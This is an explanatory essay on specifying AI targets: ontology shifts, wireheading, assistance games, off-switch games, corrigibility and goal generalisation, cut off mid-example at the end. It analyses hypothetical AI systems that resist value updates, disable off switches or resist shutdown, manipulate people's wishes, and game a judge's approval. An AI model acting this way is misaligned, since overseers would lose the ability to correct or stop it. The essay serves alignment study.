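Some latent variables refer to nothing. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The AI can seemingly ignore ghosts if they don't exist, but Demski imagines a harder case, in which a person justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by saying that these please the ancestors' ghosts.

Someone who has used ghosts to explain their values might, on learning that ghosts don't exist, keep the values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop every value they had explained that way and keep only pleasures such as dancing. Or they might try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway. An AI that could predict their reaction would still face a problem if the person didn't trust that reaction and wanted time and help to think it through.

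A shard theory reply to Demski plays down the danger because most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so the person would go on protecting their family much as before. This is plausible for most people, whose values have many separate supports. It is less reassuring for a designer who defines a single target in terms of a single concept.

The theory used to define a real target, such as diamond, may change. The ontology identification problem is deciding what the target should mean after such a change. An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. Suppose a chemist in 1900 had specified diamond as a crystal of carbon atoms, each with weight 12 and bonded to four others like it. Physicists later discovered isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. About 1.1% of carbon atoms have weight 13, and they form the same bonds.

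A system that kept the old weight requirement would count an atom only if it and its four neighbours all weighed 12. The probability of this is 0.989^5, or about 95%, so roughly one atom in twenty in a natural diamond would no longer count. The system might spend a lot of money purifying carbon. If it instead kept only the bond requirement, it would count every atom. The chemist's wording fit both readings, because nobody in 1900 knew that they differed.

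A deeper change could remove atoms from the list of basic things, as quantum field theory does. If the system's value function still depended on an entry called "carbon atom" that no longer existed, every plan might score zero, leaving the system no reason to prefer one to another. Jewellers didn't stop caring about diamonds when physics changed, and Wentworth notes that people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields. So some learners can keep a target when their theory changes, but this doesn't explain how to build such a learner.

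### Scoring plans with present values

Daniel Dewey's observation-utility maximisers, a kind of agent he described in 2011, solve one part of the specification problem, at least in theory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares them with reward-maximising agents by imagining that the reward comes from a box. A reward-maximiser predicts what the box will output after each plan, while an observation-utility agent predicts what will happen under each plan and uses the box as it is now to score that prediction.

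Suppose one plan makes 10 diamonds, and another makes none but rewires the diamond counter to read 1,000. The reward-maximiser compares 10 with 1,000 and rewires the counter. The observation-utility agent scores both outcomes with its present value function, compares 10 with 0, and makes the diamonds. Let h be a possible history of actions and observations, and P(h | a) its probability under plan a. The reward-maximiser chooses the plan with the highest sum of P(h | a) × R(h) over all histories, where R(h) is the reward it receives in history h. The observation-utility agent replaces R(h) with U(h), where U is its present value function.

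This removes the incentive to seize the reward signal, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. It doesn't guarantee that U recognises diamonds. If U counts diamond-like shapes in camera images, taping a photograph of diamonds over the lens will score well without any change to U. *Embedded Agency* warns that only decent statistical recognition of objects could lead back to wireheading in this way. If U wrongly accepts one in a thousand non-diamonds, a system that considers 10,000 easy-to-make substitutes can expect to find ten that pass, and it will make whichever is easiest to make. An error rate that would be acceptable for sorting jewellery could therefore result in a system that makes no diamonds.

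A designer can instead compute U from the agent's model of the environment, so that U reflects the fact that a lens is taped. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that errors in the model then become errors in the values. It also says these errors can be difficult to correct later, because an agent that maximises its present values may predict that a planned update would lower its score by those values, and act to prevent the update. For example, the system whose values specify carbon of weight 12 would have a reason to stop its designers from telling it about isotopes.

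Dewey's value learners are meant to be open to such correction. They hold a probability distribution over possible value functions and update it on what they observe. U(h) is then an average of the candidate functions, weighted by how probable each would be after history h. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone that must score its actions by the values it will hold after learning from them. This doesn't bring back ordinary wireheading, because a fixed rule determines which experiences count as evidence about the values, and the drone gains nothing by physically editing its own memory.

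Someone still has to write that rule. As *Embedded Agency* explains, a value learner can't treat U as a black box whose outputs it learns to predict, so humans have to specify a starting distribution that relates evidence to values. With a poor one, the agent could count a bribed inspector's approval as evidence that the tray holds diamonds. The agent might also find it easier to change what people want than to satisfy them, a danger that grows when the target is cooperation with people. Dewey's design describes the sort of system a principal should hope for, but it doesn't explain how to train one, and nobody installs U by hand in a neural network trained by gradient descent.

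### Writing the target as a training story

In 2021, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that developers write a training story, an account of what they expect training to produce and why. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes its two parts. The training goal states what the finished model should be doing "mechanistically", meaning the internal process it should use as well as the outputs it should give. The training rationale explains how and why training would produce such a model.

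That paper's own target is a model that only predicts and has no goals of its own. It argues that training a language model to predict text is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that tools for inspecting the model may cover the remaining risk. The paper also asks whether such a model would be useful enough to reduce the danger from other AI systems, and whether it would be much harder to build than the alternatives. These questions matter because a target is a poor choice if it is too expensive to train for or leaves the system useless.

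"Get a high reward for diamonds" is not specific enough as a training goal, because it fits every column in the table of stones. A better goal would be a system whose model of the world contains a variable that tracks real diamonds, including unseen ones, and which chooses plans by their predicted effect on that variable. Such a system would gain nothing from a taped lens. It would also need to keep pursuing the same stones after its understanding of physics improved.

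The rationale might start with a model that has already learned about the physical world from text, images and video, and so has a concept of diamond before it receives any reward. The developer then rewards it for obtaining diamonds, but not for obtaining moissanite, glass or photographs of diamonds. The developer hopes that training will strengthen the existing diamond concept as a guide to action, because this would change the network less than building a new concept of "whatever the inspector approves". Turner's training plan for diamonds develops this kind of rationale in much more detail.

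Writing the story out this way separates it into claims that someone can test individually. The diamond concept may be missing before the reward starts, or it may include moissanite. Training may instead strengthen the concept of "shiny stone" or of reward. A developer who wrote only "reward the machine when the probe reads diamond" would have a training setup but no stated reason to expect diamonds from it. Writing the claims out doesn't make them true, and someone still has to match the phrase "a variable that tracks real diamonds" to millions of numbers in a network.

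### Whether machines learn the same concepts as people

The rationale depends on the model already having something close to the human concept of diamond. The natural abstractions hypothesis is that many different learners will arrive at similar concepts because the world contains the patterns. In support of this, Wentworth argues that examining one tree gives information about other trees, and that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice and use this. Diamond is an even better example because its hardness, its heat conduction and the way it bends light all follow from one crystal structure, so a learner that groups diamonds together can measure one of these properties and predict the others.

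Language models provide some support for the hypothesis. They usually understand which object a person means by "the butter", although no programmer has defined butter for them. In 2025, researchers at Cornell University also found a way to translate between the text embeddings of different models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and each model has its own coding. The researchers trained their translator without matched pairs of embeddings, which would hardly be possible unless the models arranged texts in similar ways.

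This is evidence that the models resemble one another, but only indirect evidence that they resemble people. The models may share concepts because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing that already contained them. That explanation would reassure a principal about systems that keep learning from people, but less so about a system that went on to learn mostly from its own experiments.

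A more capable system might find better concepts than ours. Physicists kept the word "gravity" when they moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's, but its meaning changed considerably. An AI's most useful concept of a fusion generator might likewise leave out the safety rules that an engineer takes for granted. A system could also predict how people use a word without having a concept that covers the same things. For example, it could predict perfectly that the inspector will call moissanite "diamond" while knowing that it isn't one.

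Even if a concept inside the network exactly matched the intended one, the principal would still have to find it, or find a training signal that distinguishes it from similar concepts, and then get the system to act on it. The last step is necessary because a system can understand the word "diamond" perfectly well and still make something else.

The hypothesis therefore seems to make the diamond problem considerably easier, but it doesn't solve it. It helps less with depression, because researchers still dispute whether depression is a single condition, and it doesn't help with ghosts at all. Human welfare probably involves concepts of all three kinds, which is a reason to look for a target that doesn't require the principal to list them.

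## Specifying cooperation with humans

An AI system could have the goal of cooperating with people while knowing little about what they want, and learn the rest as it works, just as a new office assistant can set out to help her manager before she knows what the manager is working on. In his essay on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski describes such a goal as a compressed pointer. The system's goal would be aligned with people's goals without being identical to them. It might also be much simpler, since a rule for finding out what people want can be short even if a full description of what they want is very long.

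A pointer also stays accurate when people's values change. Suppose people wanted to please ghosts, then stopped believing in them. A system with the goal "whatever these people want" would have a reason to find out what they wanted now, but one with a fixed list of their old values would keep trying to please ghosts.

### What the phrase leaves open

The goal "cooperate with humans" leaves open which humans the system should cooperate with. A hospital's booking system could serve the patient on the phone, the hospital that pays for it, or the patients further down the waiting list. If all three want the same thing in every training case, the principal won't know which of them the system has learned to serve.

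The phrase also leaves open whether people's present wishes count or the ones they would have after careful thought. Suppose a man tells a shopping assistant in the morning never to buy him cigarettes, and at midnight asks it for a packet. Most people would call the morning wish the considered one, but the assistant needs a standard to judge that. Demski lists several candidates. Under iterated amplification, a person's considered opinion is the answer they would give with help from other people who have the same kind of help. Under debate, it is whatever wins an idealised argument between AI systems, judged by humans. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would think if they were smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. Critics of this last idea object that idealising the same people in different ways could give different answers, and Yudkowsky considers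 it far too ambitious for a first attempt.

When people disagree, the system needs a rule for combining their wishes. Suppose Ann and Ben share a room, and opening the window is worth 5 to Ann and -4 to Ben. A system that adds up their values opens the window, while one that requires everyone's consent leaves it shut. But Ben's choices don't determine the unit for his values. If the system had written his value as -8, which fits his choices equally well, adding up would also leave the window shut. A principal can't avoid choosing a rule by telling the system to "just cooperate", because any way of cooperating with both people implies one.

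### A reward that only the human knows

The best-known formal version of the idea, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), models one human and one robot. It builds on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. A robot that adopted that reward as its own might watch a person make coffee every morning and end up trying to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot's objective is always for the human to do well by the human's own reward, and the robot has to learn what that reward is.

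The game has two players, H and R. It begins with a draw of a starting state s and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only H sees θ. At each step both players see the state and choose actions, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). They try to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. When the robot sees the human act, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

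P(θ | a_H) ∝ P(a_H | s, θ) × P(θ)

The first term on the right is a model of the human, which gives the probability that someone who wants θ would act that way. If this model is wrong, the robot can infer the wrong θ even from accurate observations.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In the paper's example, a person wants a mixture of paperclips and staples, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only the value of her own items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50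 of each, worth 50, so the total rises from 46.92 to 51.

With good coordination, she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower end of this range, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item. An observer who assumed that she was making what she liked best would infer that θ is exactly 0.5. The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. Demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate than demonstrations designed only to collect the most reward.

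If a robot doesn't expect its user to teach it, the user may have no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the human wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape can take it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts with probability b on the right shape. It assumes that someone building the other shape would pick the side half the time, so after seeing the human place a block there, it raises its probability only to 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.3 this is 0.46, so the robot still considers the wrong shape more likely and completes it. The same happens for any b below one third, and putting the block on top would make the robot more confident in the wrong shape.

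They propose a robot that expects people to choose actions partly for what those actions communicate. It assumes that someone who wanted the other shape would avoid the ambiguous side placement, so it can infer the intended shape as soon as a block is placed at the side. Earlier critics worried that such a robot would make mistakes with a user who wasn't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it responds more to people's actions whether or not they are trying to teach. This seems to be an advantage in their game, but their proof covers only a special class of games.

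### The off switch

A system that is unsure what people want also has a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot considering an action whose value to a human it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Switching off has a value of 0.

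Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. A human who makes no mistakes permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6, which is still better than acting at once or doing nothing, which is worth 0.

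The result changes if the robot becomes 99% confident that the action is worth +10.

| Robot's choice | Value at 60% confidence | Value at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.89 |

At 99% confidence, the robot does better by acting than by deferring to the human who sometimes errs. If the action is worth +10 with probability p and the human errs at rate e, deferring beats acting by 20(1 − p)(1 − e) − 10pe, which is the harm she prevents minus the good she blocks. With e = 0.1, acting is better once p exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. With e = 0, deferring never does worse than acting, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any beliefs the robot might have. They also prove that a robot with no uncertainty defers only to a perfectly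 rational human.

A robot shouldn't always defer to humans. One of their examples is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Making the robot as unsure as possible is also a poor way to secure deference, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't do much for them. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives the robot a machine-learning model that estimates the human's values from messages she sends. If she is only partly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if the model leaves it some uncertainty about those values. A model that gives a single best guess with no measure of doubt is therefore a poor basis for a system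 that people need to be able to stop.

### Building houses from a hidden blueprint

Games of this kind are called assistance games, and for years researchers could solve only tiny ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Even so, most games researchers solved had around ten possible goals or fewer.

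*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both players gain one point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one point when either makes a mistake.

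An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because it didn't know the blueprint and usually placed the wrong block early in training. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for its own blocks. This small change helped slightly, but it made the cooperative game partly competitive. They warn that such an assistant could gain by preventing the human from building.

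In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the blueprint and the human's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. Working with a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and saved the human only around four actions.

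Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

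This is good evidence that training can produce an assistant that infers a hidden goal and acts on it. But the developers had the blueprint for every training house, so they could compute the true reward and teach the network to predict blueprints from labelled examples, and nobody has an equivalent specification of human welfare. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results also fit both "help this person" and "finish houses like these, using the person's moves as clues". An example with a person who wanted to demolish a house, or to build one without help, would have distinguished the two.

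Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as the moves, a hidden task description as the goal, and a second model judging whether the task was done. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses parts of this plan. In its method, a language model lists what a user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. On household tasks with simulated users, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, and were worse than the method at judging when a question would help.

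The method requires no training, because a procedure around the model determines when to ask. It therefore makes the whole system more cooperative without changing what the model pursues. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead describes how to train a model to ask questions, by having it practise on simulated users, some patient and some impatient, who have left out details of what they want.

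### What behaviour doesn't settle

All these systems need some assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this assumption can't be inferred from behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations.

Suppose a woman puts sugar in her tea every day. One explanation is that she likes sugar and is good at getting what she likes. Another is that she hates sugar and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. A third is that she wants nothing and just follows a rule about sugar. All three predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. A computer program for the second explanation is hardly longer than one for the first, since they differ only by a couple of minus signs. The correct account of a real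 person may even be longer than the wrong ones, because it has to describe the person's particular biases. An account that treats every action as exactly what the person wanted can leave those biases out, but it implies that a chess player who loses the queen by mistake meant to lose it.

People nonetheless often work out what others want. Demski takes this as a sign that prior knowledge helps them do it, and Armstrong responds to the result by looking for more input from humans. For example, a designer could assume that someone who shouts "oh no!" after a move regrets it. A defender of shard theory adds that a learner which models itself as wanting things would find it unnatural to model others as wanting the opposite of what they pursue. Language models also seem to pick up many of these assumptions from human writing, which is why Nguyen-Hien and colleagues can ask one what a user might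 mean.

That answer is probably good enough for the tea example. It is weaker when people disagree about whether an action reflects a wish or a mistake, as with a gambler who returns to the casino every week. A system trained on human judgements will inherit that disagreement, and observing the gambler more won't resolve it.

### Changing what people want

A system that has learned people's wishes correctly might still find it easier to change those wishes than to satisfy them. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, because the system tampers with the people instead of with its own reward. Suppose a man wants to write a novel, and an assistant could either help him, satisfying 40% of that wish, or persuade him to want only television and satisfy that wish completely. If the assistant scores each plan by the wishes he will have afterwards, persuasion gets 1.0 and help with the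 novel gets 0.4. If it scores both plans by his present wishes, persuasion gets roughly 0, so the assistant helps him write.

The formal game doesn't model the robot's influence on the human's preferences, since θ stays fixed however the robot behaves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preferences change from round to round, but in a sequence fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't affect them. A good result in either setting is therefore only weak evidence about an assistant that talks to someone every day and may change what they want.

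One proposed remedy is for the system to serve only people's current wishes. It then gains nothing by changing those wishes, but its goal shifts whenever they do, and it may undo its own earlier work. Another is to serve the wishes people had when they switched the system on. This goal is more stable, but the system may resist people who have changed their minds for good reasons, or even stop them from shutting it down.

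Armstrong has also suggested that the system should plan as if it couldn't influence people's values by manipulation. Demski likes the idea but raises two difficulties. First, someone has to say which kinds of influence are manipulative, which is hard because good teaching also changes what people want. Second, the system would be planning with a false picture of the world. If Sally and Ben hear the same speech and are equally easy to sway, but the system has to treat Sally as immune, it may make plans that depend on them reacting differently, which they won't. A blunter rule, such as limiting how much the system may discuss a person's goals, would be easier to check but would also rule out useful advice.

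### When deference runs out

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. In the earlier example, suppose the robot could find out the action's true value through an investigation that subtracts 1 from the outcome's value. It would then act only if the action's value was +10, so its expected value would be 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, higher than the 4.6 from deferring to the human who errs 10% of the time.

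Yudkowsky calls the general problem "fully updated deference". Uncertainty about what humans want gives a system a reason to listen to them only while it can still learn from them. The system loses that reason once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, or has an easier way to learn it.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that this does no harm. If the robot really knows the action is good, the human is better off when it acts, and the investigation gave her 5 instead of 4.6. This is true as long as the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. But suppose the action has a side effect worth −100 that the designers never described and the robot can't represent. The robot will become very confident that the action is worth +10, and will treat a human who reaches for the switch as mistaken. People want an off switch partly to protect themselves against errors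 in the specification, and a robot that trusts its specification has no reason to keep the switch for that purpose.

Designers can make such errors less likely by having the robot consider more possibilities, but this also makes the robot less useful, and no finite list is certain to include the possibility they forgot. This is a strong reason to consider targets that don't depend on the system's estimate of what people value.

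### Narrower targets

One candidate goal is to follow instructions. Its defenders argue that it is much easier to work out what a person means by a request than what that person would want across all possible futures. Companies can also more easily sell a product that does what its customers tell it than one that protects humanity's interests as it sees fit. Because "stop" is also an instruction, the system has a reason to obey it even when it expects the result to be bad.

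Instructions still leave gaps. Someone who tells a system to "make the desert green" probably hasn't thought about the water supply of neighbouring countries, and a system that cares only about instructions has no reason to mention it. It will also carry out a criminal's instructions. Training faces the diamond inspector's problem too, because a system that aims at the judge's approval scores at least as well as one that does what the judge meant.

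An AI system could also widen people's options without working out their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to programming. The assistant learns to complete text that another language model can easily predict, such as boilerplate code, and to leave less predictable design decisions to the programmer. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the assistant doesn't have to infer anyone's values. However, people often want help with the difficult choices that this assistant leaves to them, and giving everyone more options doesn't settle conflicts between people.

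Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2024 that developers make corrigibility a system's only target. A corrigible system, roughly, treats itself as a tool that may have flaws and works to keep its principal able to find and fix them. Harms argues that any other goal could compete with corrigibility. For example, a system that values curing a disease at 100 and accepting correction at 50 does better by resisting shutdown if shutdown would prevent the cure.

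Making corrigibility the only target also addresses the problem of fully updated deference, at least in theory. A system that accepts correction in order to learn people's values loses that reason once it has learned them, but a corrigible system's reason for accepting correction doesn't depend on learning them. Harms also argues that a near miss may be recoverable, because a mostly corrigible system would help its principal find the remaining flaws, while a system with slightly wrong values would tend to protect those values.

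Whether an imperfectly corrigible system can be corrected depends on which part of corrigibility is missing. A system that reports every flaw except its habit of flattering the principal could keep that habit indefinitely. "Able to fix its flaws" also needs a definition, because a system can leave the principal with full control while persuading them never to use it. A perfectly corrigible system also gives its principal great power, whoever the principal is. Still, corrigibility seems the better first target for a developer who expects to make mistakes, since the other targets work well mainly if the specification is right the first time. A developer may later write such a target into a constitution and train on it, but the document would have to resolve the same ambiguities.

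### Caring about cooperation or gaining from it

A system may cooperate because it cares about cooperating, or because cooperation currently serves some other goal. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the second kind of cooperation can fail. Suppose two players each get 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If a cheated player never cooperates again, cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability d, the expected total is 3/(1 − d) from steady cooperation and 5 + d/(1 − d) from cheating. Cooperation therefore does at least as well as cheating only if d is at least 0.5. A player who cares only about its own payoff will cooperate at d = 0.9 and cheat at d = 0.3. A player who cares about the partner's payoff as much as its own will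 cooperate in both cases, since mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 per round, while cheating gives them 5 once and then 2 per round.

The difference matters most for a system that becomes powerful enough not to need people. A principal who tests systems only while they depend on people will see the same behaviour from both kinds.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in a 2022 essay, "Niceness is unnatural", that AI systems are unlikely to develop the first kind by default. Cooperation was useful to human ancestors, but caring about others is only one of many ways to get its benefits. He thinks humans came to care about others because of particular features of their brains and surroundings, such as small groups whose members met repeatedly and could often tell when someone was lying. An AI could get the same benefits by working out case by case when cooperation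 is useful. Even if it did acquire some kindness, it might be kind to the wrong creatures, or it might discard the kindness on reflection, as people sometimes discard impulses they no longer endorse.

Soares's argument is persuasive about what selecting for success alone is likely to produce. It is weaker when a developer deliberately rewards kindness even where it doesn't help the system succeed, which evolution didn't do. Present language models also begin by imitating human writing, which includes much kindness as well as cruelty. Soares can answer that rewarding kind behaviour may produce a system that calculates what its trainers like to see, and that imitation may produce kind behaviour without a kind motive. Both seem possible, so a principal can't infer the motive from the training method alone.

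Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, asks what kind of reward could make a learner compassionate. He points out that a learner driven by reward is indifferent by default. For example, people don't care whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves, because nothing in their reward system responds to it. Compassion is therefore surprising, and he thinks it must come from specific machinery. In 2025, he described two rewards that the human brain may generate. "Sympathy reward" makes it feel good to think of someone as happy and bad to think of them as suffering. "Approval reward" makes people feel good when they imagine that others would think well of them, even if nobody will ever find out.

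Explaining how the brain produces these rewards is hard because a friend's sadness is a learned concept that genes can't locate directly. Byrnes suggests that circuits which learn to recognise a person's own distress also respond, briefly and more weakly, when the person thinks about someone else's. Other innate signals, such as those triggered by faces and voices, would let the brain treat the two cases differently. If this is right, a designer could in principle write a reward function that works similarly.

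The approach starts from a known case, human compassion, and identifies a part of the setup that a designer could change. But nobody has built a compassionate system this way, and the same rewards also have undesirable effects in people. Someone who feels bad when thinking about suffering may help the victim, but may also look away or come to see the victim as less than human. The wish for approval that can support honesty when nobody is watching can also turn into status-seeking. In an AI, similar rewards might lead to flattery or to keeping people cheerful by any means.

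Byrnes thinks present language models behave reasonably well mainly because they imitate people, and he expects imitation to influence them less as reinforcement learning takes up more of their training. He and Soares both think kindness depends on particular machinery, so a system won't become kind just by becoming more intelligent. Soares sees this as a reason to expect that AI systems won't be kind, while Byrnes sees it as a research problem, because a designer who understood the machinery could try to build it.

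## Predicting the target a training run will produce

A principal who has chosen a target, such as diamonds or cooperation, still needs a training setup that produces it. One approach is to learn to predict the target from the setup, then search for a setup that is predicted to produce the chosen target. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies the prediction step in small agents that look for coloured shapes in mazes. Its formula for predicting the target is simple enough that a principal could also use it in reverse to choose a setup.

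### Coloured shapes in mazes

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid with one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent sees the maze as an image. It earns 1 for reaching the object, loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, and has 200 steps before the episode ends. The object can be red, blue or black, and its shape can be a cross, plus, diamond or ring.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents. They trained further agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that earns no reward, which brought the total to 298. They count 190 unique training pipelines (sequences of goals and distractors).

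Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young used every pair from a set of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour (green) or one of two new shapes, for a total of 276 test environments. They ran each agent 100 times in each environment and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either.

Training on red crosses doesn't determine what an agent should do when it meets a black cross and a red ring, so the agents might have behaved erratically. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and assumed that the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, it should then choose A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices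 on the rest. Excluding near ties, the agents preferred the object with the higher score in 89.73% of cases, so their preferences were fairly coherent. The tests only compared objects with one another and don't show whether an agent would prefer an object to a picture of it.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence. The agent trained on red crosses went mainly for crosses, while the agent trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things and only weakly for diamonds. Their rewards were equally correct, but this type of network learns crosses more readily than diamonds. A principal who wants an agent that seeks red things should therefore train it on red diamonds rather than red crosses.

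Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly pursued blue objects and diamonds, though neither earned a reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage made the agent value that feature more and taught it less about the new feature. For example, an agent that had learned to pursue red before training on red crosses came to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the result considerably.

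### A formula for what training does

Brown and Young's forecasting method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. Let φ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which colour and shape an object has. The object's value to the agent is

V = φ · Sw

where S, the saliency matrix, is a table of how readily the network learns each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. If the maze contains only that object, the agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−V), the logistic function of V. If there are two objects, the probability of reaching each is proportional to e^V, and reaching neither counts as an option with a value of 0.

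The simulated training increases J = p + τh(p) for the goal object. Here h(p) is the entropy of p, which is highest at p = 0.5, and τ is a number that controls how far training stops short of certainty. By the chain rule, the gradient of J with respect to w is

(1 − τV) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The first factor is the effect of p on J, the second is the effect of V on p, and the third is the effect of w on V. Since the first two are single numbers, every step of training moves w along the same line, in the direction Sᵀφ. Movement stops when 1 − τV = 0, or V = 1/τ. If w was w₀ before this stage, it ends at w₀ + αSᵀφ, and setting the goal's value to 1/τ gives

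α = (1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Geometrically, the settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, φ · Sw = 1/τ, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. Training projects w onto this hyperplane by moving it to the nearest point there. A second stage then projects w onto the second goal's hyperplane. Each stage changes w only as much as it has to, which is how the formula accounts for the persistence of early goals.

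S, τ and a starting value for w contain 57 adjustable numbers in total. Brown and Young fitted one set of these numbers to all 298 agents. They compared the full method with a memoryless version that uses only the last stage and an order-blind version that treats the stages as simultaneous. The scores below measure the gap between predicted and observed choices (the KL divergence), so a perfect forecast would score 0.

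| Version | Tested on held-out pipelines | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Memoryless | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The memoryless version does clearly worse than the full one, so a forecaster needs to know about the earlier stage. Leaving aside the chance of reaching neither object, the full method picked the preferred object in 79% of pairs and the memoryless version in 72%. The order-blind version does almost as well as the full one, which suggests either that order explains little of the difference between agents or that the formula doesn't yet capture its effect properly.

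Brown and Young point out that they used one type of network, one training algorithm, one kind of task and at most two stages. They also trained each pipeline only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from chance. The formula assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it can't describe an agent that likes red crosses and blue rings but dislikes blue crosses and red rings.

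### From a forecast to a choice

This invented example uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A principal wants an agent that goes for red things of any shape. Each shape has a saliency of 1, red has 0.5, and black has 0. Learning one feature doesn't affect the others, w starts at 0, and 1/τ is 5, so a fully trained agent reaches its goal about 99% of the time. The principal tests the agent by offering it a choice between a red object of a new shape and a black cross.

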